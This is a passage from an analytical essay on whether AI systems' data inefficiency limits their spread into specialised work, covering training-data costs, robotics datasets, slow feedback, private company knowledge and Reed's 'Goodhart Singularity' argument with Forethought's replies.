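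The cost model leaves out computing, so it overstates the advantage of an efficient learner. If each of the 100,000 specialities needed $500,000 of computing, as Mercor's experiment did, the computing would cost $50 billion, five times as much as the data. Some methods that save data also use far more computation. Beyond a certain point, then, needing less data would not reduce the total cost much.

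### Paying for inefficiency

Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that a developer can pay to teach a model common kinds of work. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, and could then work on only one project at a time. But a developer who trains a model that way can run it in billions of sessions. Foody, quoted by Минфин, similarly writes that people will teach an agent a piece of work once so that it can do the work a million times.

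Developers can't spread the cost of running the model in the same way, though Epoch AI points out that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

So far Anthropic's finances support Patel's view. 정 reports from company filings that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It still made an operating loss of $693 million, which 정 attributes largely to computing and infrastructure. A billion dollars a year for environments would be a small part of both its revenue and its costs.

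Money may not be the only limit. One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that if each skill needs hundreds of experts, developers will run short of people with rare knowledge before they run short of chips. The suppliers Barber and Denain interviewed describe a different problem. One founder said finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may, for instance, hand in answers they got from a language model. The managing and checking could make data for the thousandth speciality slow to produce even if the developer could easily afford it.

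Nathan Lambert would rather see developers build on what models already do well. In his comment on Dwarkesh Patel's essay, he compares the interest in data efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on weaknesses instead of making the most of strengths. He says an AI that learned like a brain might not be the most interesting kind, and he thinks developers are right to push existing methods as fast as they can and work out how to make money from them later.

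Lambert suggests that efficient learning might take $100 trillion of research. If so, it would be better to buy inefficient data for all 100,000 specialities, which would cost about a thirtieth as much. But if the research cost $1 trillion, it would pay for itself the first time a developer covered those specialities. Lambert offers his figure only as a possibility, and nobody has a good way to estimate it. His stronger argument is that current methods already bring returns, while a breakthrough might not come for decades.

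Patel replies that it makes sense for laboratories to keep scaling what works, but he is more interested in what the difference between models and people implies about the future. If models are this useful without learning efficiently, he argues, a system that combined efficient learning with a computer's speed and capacity to train on vast amounts of data would be far more powerful. The two mostly disagree about where research money should go. Inefficient learning could still be what keeps models out of rare specialities, even if fixing it were a poor investment.

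### Work that changes

Buying data in advance works best when the job stays the same. Patel thinks many jobs regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He includes software engineering, where AI developers have had the most success. He would bet that employers will want more human software engineers in 2028 than they do now, partly because AI makes those engineers more productive.

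In the cost model, if a fifth of each speciality went out of date every year, a developer with an inefficient learner would have to spend about $6 billion a year to keep 900 occupations current, and about $700 billion a year for 100,000 specialities. With the efficient learner, keeping the 100,000 current would cost $2 billion a year. Even with inefficient learning, renewal is affordable for common work, but it adds greatly to the cost of rare work.

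Collecting the data also takes time. A hundred people working full time would need more than three years to record 693,000 hours. At the same rate of change, about half of the oldest material would be out of date by the time they finished. Paying them more wouldn't speed this up, because the work still has to be recorded hour by hour. The efficient learner would need 20 hours from each person, or half a working week.

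Some changes, such as a new expenses policy, need no training, because a model can read them before each task. For skills specific to a single role, Forethought expects AI systems to shadow the person who does the job, as an apprentice would. It accepts that this would be slower.

Companies can also collect training data as they work. The start-up Trajectory connects an open model to a client's software, gathers feedback on its work and automatically retrains the model, according to Inc. Russia. Its clients include Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Rogo, which uses the platform to train models to value businesses. Foody writes that a company can adapt an open model with a fraction of the resources a leading laboratory uses.

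Feedback from ordinary use costs much less per hour than commissioned data and stays current, but a small workforce produces little of it. Ten contract lawyers work about 20,800 hours a year, so they would take 33 years to supply a learner that needs 693,000 hours and five weeks to supply one that needs 2,000.

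## Which data would an efficient learner still lack?

In five weeks, ten contract lawyers could supply the 2,000 hours of recorded work that an efficient learner needs, but only if their firm shared the recordings and the recordings showed what a newcomer has to learn. Some work has never been recorded, and some decisions take years to show results. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether developers can get the data at all, as well as on how much they need and what it costs.

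### Robots

Robotics looks like the clearest case of missing data. Robots usually learn from video paired with a record of the robot's movements, and the web has almost none of that. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Ken Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. He wrote that, at the rate companies were collecting robot data, matching the larger dataset would take 100,000 years.

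Companies have since collected data faster by recording people instead of robots. The robotics company Generalist reported 270,000 hours of recordings in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Five months later, in April 2026, it had more than half a million hours, mostly from people who wore its recording devices during ordinary activities. Xiaomi trained a robot model on over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). The paper explains that controlling real robots remotely is expensive and tends to produce data on a narrow range of tasks.

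Half a million hours is about 57 years, or 1/1,750 of Goldberg's 100,000 years. At Generalist's recent pace of roughly 550,000 hours a year, closing the gap would take about 1,600 years.

But Goldberg's figure measures how much data today's models take in, and a learner might need far less to handle objects well. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, and Generalist's recordings are already nearly five times that long. The recordings lack some of what a child gets, since a child decides what to try and feels the result. Even so, a learner as efficient as a person probably wouldn't need thousands of years of recordings.

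In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls robotics an algorithms problem because people can do useful work by remotely controlling existing robots after very little training. If a person can do a job with the robot's arms, the arms aren't what prevents software from doing it.

In several studies, people learned to control robots quickly. In *Mobile ALOHA* (2024), eight students had three minutes of free practice with a two-armed robot, watched an expert do each task and then tried it five times. Their average time fell from 46 to 28 seconds for wiping up wine and from 75 to 36 seconds for using a cabinet, close to the expert's speed. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), operators succeeded in fewer than half of their first two attempts to line up a virtual marker with a physical one, but all of them succeeded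 on the sixth. In *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018), 15 people with profound motor impairments operated a robot for an average of 72 minutes before using it to take a standard test of arm function.

People take longer to learn delicate tasks. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) gave ten beginners a three-minute video and ten trials per task. All ten managed the first task, but they initially struggled with another that required precise force and coordination between both hands. With the control method in *DexTeleop-0* (2026), novices meshed gears in 44 per cent of attempts, while experienced operators did so in 90 per cent.

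A program can need far more practice than this for a single task. In *SuperSuit* (2026), a robot learning to stack crates succeeded in none of 20 tests after 10 demonstrations, in 8 after 110, and in 15 after 410. Collecting the 410 demonstrations took about 31 hours. The people and the program did different tasks, so the results don't give an exact ratio of the practice each needs.

Broad pretraining reduces the amount of data a robot needs for each new task. Generalist's GEN-0 model succeeded in an average of 19 per cent of attempts at three tasks without pretraining and 64 per cent with it. GEN-1, which had more data and better methods, reached 99 per cent with about an hour of robot data per task. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported an average of 59 per cent on ten new tasks after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds.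 Ten training steps on five minutes of data per task raised this to 83 per cent. These are the company's own figures for short tasks such as opening a jar, and a robot that cleans a kitchen has to do hundreds of such tasks in the right order.

Better methods can also reduce the amount of data needed. Fox News describes a robot arm that learned 1,000 everyday tasks from under 24 hours of demonstrations, an average of less than 90 seconds per task. Its software treats reaching an object and handling it as separate problems, and reuses movements from similar tasks.

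Generalist has claimed that robotics is "no longer limited by data", but it kept training GEN-1.5 for over eight months because the model was still improving with more data. *EgoScale* (2026) found a similar pattern with 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video. Each doubling of the hours reduced prediction error by about the same amount, and models with lower errors did better on real robots. So today's learners can still use more data, even if an efficient one could manage with what exists.

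An efficient learner would mainly lack data on touch and force. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) distinguishes breadth, meaning the range of objects and places a robot can handle, from the precision of its movements, and argues that data that improves one does little to improve the other. Goldberg adds that simulation works well for walking and flying but poorly for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from it. Somebody therefore has to record contact with real objects. The beginners' improvement within ten trials suggests that an efficient learner might need only a modest amount of this data.

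### Measurements nobody has made

Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has hundreds of similar small tasks, so a separate training project for each would not be worthwhile. A new colleague learns from a few corrections. A model that learned more efficiently would solve this problem, because the slides exist and the biologist can say which dots are macrophages.

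No amount of skill with slides would show whether an untested drug works. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients on the usual treatment have a heart attack during a trial, and that a new drug would reduce this to 8 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 patients

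The 7.84 comes from the significance level and the 80 per cent chance. The rest of the formula depends on how common heart attacks are and how much the drug helps. The formula has no term for how efficiently the person or program reading the results can learn.

Some of the data AI would need comes from studies that nobody has run yet, as Transformer notes in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. For example, a prediction about a new drug is uncertain until someone measures the effect. A learner that understood more biology could still choose better drugs to test, and it might use experiments on similar molecules to predict some results, which would reduce the number of failed trials.

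### Knowledge that companies keep to themselves

Patel thinks people underrate how much of a typical job depends on skills and context specific to one company. The company has this knowledge but may not want to share it, because its competitors could end up using a model trained on its data. Forethought observes that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

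Forethought expects some companies to sell their data anyway. If a model could use their knowledge throughout the economy, an AI company could pay the sellers more than they would have earned from it themselves, perhaps in its own shares. Forethought puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which an AI company trains a model on one company's data for that company's use only. The company keeps its advantage, but the model learns more slowly than it would from many companies' combined data.

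Exclusive deals depend on efficient learning. A model that needs 2,000 hours of experience of a job can learn from one small firm, while one that needs 693,000 hours has to combine records from many firms, each of which has a reason to refuse. Similarly, an assistant that learned efficiently could pick up its user's habits from that user's messages alone.

Forethought also gives reasons why the deals might fail. Companies may not trust the AI company to keep its promise, employees may resist training their replacements, and some chief executives want to keep running their own business. Others may hold out for a better price.

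Forethought illustrates the last problem with an imaginary sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the third company could demand $4 of that because everyone would still need its ingredient. The two sellers would share the remaining $1, which is less than the $2 they earned before. If all three agreed to sell and split the $9, at least one would get $3 or less, so that company would do better to hold out for $4.

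The AI company could get round this by making its offer valid only if all three accept. A company that refused would then go back to earning $1. Such an offer would be much harder to arrange with hundreds of companies, and Forethought isn't sure how realistic its example is.

Forethought is less worried about privacy law. Companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, and a model could train on a company's own computers, though heavily regulated industries might still face significant delays. Forethought also expects competition to reduce resistance, because once one company in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard not to do the same.

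### Skills that few people have

Some training data is scarce because few people have the skills to produce it. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning environments. He told Transformer that it takes red teamers, experts in attacking AI systems, to build environments for defending models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. There are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", he said. He also warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

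A learner as efficient as a person would ease this shortage, because apprentices can learn from a single master. But they need more than a recording of her work, which shows what she did but often not what she noticed or why she rejected the alternatives. Apprentices can ask questions and have failed attempts corrected on the spot, but both take up the master's time. If an efficient learner needed 500 hours of an expert's attention, a field with ten experts could train it without much trouble. Today's methods, which may need hundreds of experts, could not cover that field.

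Reed is more pessimistic. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating the work and answering the AI's questions. He told Transformer that developers would need months of such data to begin, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use the new kind of data. Such delays could add several years. His argument gives good reason to doubt that a developer could switch on an efficient learner and have it master chipmaking straight away, even if the learner works well.

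### Feedback that arrives late

AlphaZero could master chess in four hours because every game ended with a clear result that it could learn from immediately. Finding out whether a drug against ageing works might take 60 years. If each result takes two years to arrive, a learner gets at most five rounds of feedback in ten years. Running a thousand trials at once increases the number of results in each round, but not the number of rounds.

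When an outcome takes years to appear, people often rely on early signs. A doctor watches a patient's blood pressure rather than waiting for a stroke, and an investor watches a new company's first orders. An efficient learner could use the same signs and might find better ones. But researchers know that blood pressure predicts strokes because they followed patients for many years, and each new sign would also have to be checked against later outcomes at least once.

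Safety can also make feedback slow. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars had taken decades to develop, partly because a car can't crash thousands of times to learn from its mistakes. A teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours makes far fewer dangerous mistakes along the way. More efficient learning would therefore help when feedback is slow because mistakes are dangerous, but much less when results take a long time to appear.

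### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed builds these shortages into a general argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He wants to show that automating AI research would not quickly produce a system that is far better than people at everything. His argument has five steps:

1. People and machines become good at most things only by practising them.
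2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have data that a model could practise on.
3. Better data efficiency can't fix this, because most of that data doesn't exist anywhere.
4. Simulation and synthetic data can't fix it either.
5. So the data will become available only as people use AI throughout the economy.

Reed supports the claim about practice by pointing to how uneven today's models are. He writes that they can outscore law graduates on the bar exam yet consistently lose at noughts and crosses. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes each environment as a week of an engineer's work on a single failure. Both are good evidence that today's training carries over poorly from one task to another. They are weaker evidence about an efficient learner, which would also need practice but might need only a few hours of it. GPT-6 Astra also had to practise the games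 in ARC-AGI-3, and it did so within the game.

Reed admits that his second step is partly a guess. He supports it by asking how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He thinks that, with current levels of talent and computing power, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing code, and that most other kinds of work lack comparable data now. Forethought's recordings of 1,000 people per occupation would come to about 620 million hours for 900 occupations. Reed's estimate, if it means at least 20 billion hours, is more than 30 times that.

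Reed's third step is the strongest challenge to the argument that AI uses data inefficiently, since greater efficiency doesn't help a learner that has no relevant data. But data can be missing either because an event has never happened or because nobody recorded it. People negotiate contracts every day, and a company could start recording them now. A new negotiator at a law firm also starts with no practice, then learns by watching colleagues and taking on small cases. How long she needs depends on how efficiently she learns, and the same would be true of a machine. The third step therefore holds only for a learner whose developer can't collect new data.

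Reed's objections to simulation are harder to answer. A simulation needs a way to score success, and a model that doesn't understand a task can't judge whether it has improved at it. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the SWE-bench benchmark. He also argues, more tentatively, that some data doesn't exist until people make choices. Nobody can simulate how customers will react to a product if the customers themselves don't yet know. He compares this to playing a twelve-hour board game, where he plans his strategy for weeks and the other players make it useless within minutes.

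Forethought's essay contains a reply to each step.

| Reed's step | Forethought's reply |
|---|---|
| Competence needs practice | A learning algorithm can transfer to new work even when a trained network can't |
| Companies lack the data | 1,000 people per job could record 300 years of experience in four months |
| Efficiency can't supply missing data | An efficient learner needs only as much as a person, and the data can be messy |
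| Simulation can't supply it | Developers can test a learner on very different digital tasks and check it on some real ones |
| Only wide use of AI will supply it | Recordings, purchases and exclusive deals can supply it quickly |

Reed partly accepts the last reply. He says an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. He also grants that AI companies can learn programming and some legal and marketing work from their own staff. But he doubts that developers could recognise a good continual learner without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought thinks digital tasks are already varied enough for most of that testing.

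They also disagree about speed. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid acceleration in AI research. Transformer reports that sceptics such as Reed think the process could take several years longer, or decades. Nobody has tried to teach an efficient learner an occupation from recordings, so neither side has a direct test to cite. But both think developers would have to collect data from the real world, and a more efficient learner would need less of it.

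### New knowledge and better-than-human data

Models are at a disadvantage with techniques too new to have a literature, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax. Efficient learning should mostly remove this disadvantage, because a single write-up could then teach a technique to later models. But the inventor may not be able to explain the technique well at first. Forethought points out that physicists understand general relativity much better now than Einstein did in 1917. Any learner would have to work out what the first papers left unclear, though thousands of copies of a model could practise with the technique at once.

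Efficient learning helps less with what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or their work. Developers can improve their data up to that ceiling by filtering it or hiring better experts. To go further, they need examples better than anything people have produced, which no learner can extract from human work, however efficient it is.

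An efficient learner could still produce the data it lacks. A model might think about a problem for much longer than usual and then train on its best answer, so that it reaches that answer faster next time. Experts can also set problems that they couldn't solve but whose answers they can check. Forethought therefore expects progress to slow above the ceiling but not stop.

It also argues that the ceiling wouldn't prevent AI progress from accelerating. In its example, AI would normally take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If both steps took 50 per cent longer, they would take six months and a month and a half, so progress would still accelerate. But the example assumes the same proportional delay at each step. If answers became harder to check as they moved further beyond human ability, the second step might take six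 times as long, which would make it six months, the same as the first, and progress wouldn't accelerate.

Forethought gives one reason to expect a small effect, which is that data quality in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, yet progress may not have slowed. This reason is strongest for mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer of any quality. It applies less to legal strategy or management, where people may not recognise work that is better than their own.

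### Learning from use

Reed and Patel expect AI to gain much of its experience by working. Goldberg recommends that robots start with narrow jobs, collect data as they work and then move on to related jobs. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, has machines that sort parcels in warehouses and postal facilities. In four years they sorted over 100 million parcels and recorded 22 years of data. A few times an hour a machine drops a parcel and a person helps. According to Goldberg, the data improved the sorting and helped Ambi develop machines that stack parcels, which is a very different task. Waymo's cars likewise collect data as they carry passengers, and remote operators help when a car meets something unfamiliar.

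These examples show that use can pay for data collection. They are weaker evidence of how much the data improved the robots, because Goldberg also gives much of the credit to conventional engineering, such as programs that calculate how an arm must move to reach a point. Companies needed that engineering to make the robots reliable enough to sell, and without customers there would have been no data. A robot would also learn little about cooking from 22 years of data on handling parcels. Software companies such as Trajectory similarly retrain models on clients' feedback, but each client's feedback mostly concerns its own work.

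Like a trainee, an efficient learner could start work earlier because it would need less practice to become useful. Patel also expects that copies of a model, unlike trainees, will be able to take different jobs and later combine what they learned in one shared model. If 1,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours in a year, the shared model would gain two million hours of experience. But in December 2025 he thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn continually as well as a person does. Combining what copies learned would also require customers to give up the promise that nobody will train on their data. If they refused, each copy could learn only from its own employer, and efficiency would matter even more.

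### What better learning would change

The table sorts the cases by what would happen if AI learned as efficiently as people do.

| Missing data | Effect of efficient learning | What would still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory's or office's way of doing things | Solves | Access and a few corrections |
| Everyday robot tasks | Mostly solves | Some recordings with touch and force |
| Newly invented techniques | Mostly solves | A clear explanation, or time to experiment |
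| Private company knowledge | Eases | The company's consent |
| Skills that few people have | Eases | Some of the experts' time |
| Customers' reactions to something new | Eases | Real customers |
| Work better than the best people's | Eases slightly | A reliable way to recognise it |
| Experiments nobody has run | Leaves | The experiment |
| Results that take years | Leaves | Years |

People also lack the results of future experiments. A pharmacologist doesn't know which untested drug will slow ageing, yet she can do her job. Missing measurements and slow results would limit how fast AI could advance medicine, but they wouldn't stop it from learning what pharmacologists already do.

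AI is at a disadvantage to people in getting private knowledge. A company shows a new employee its files because she can do only one job at a time and her contract forbids her from sharing them with a competitor. A model can work for every competitor at once, so the company has more reason to keep its files from a model than from an employee, even if both would learn equally well from them.
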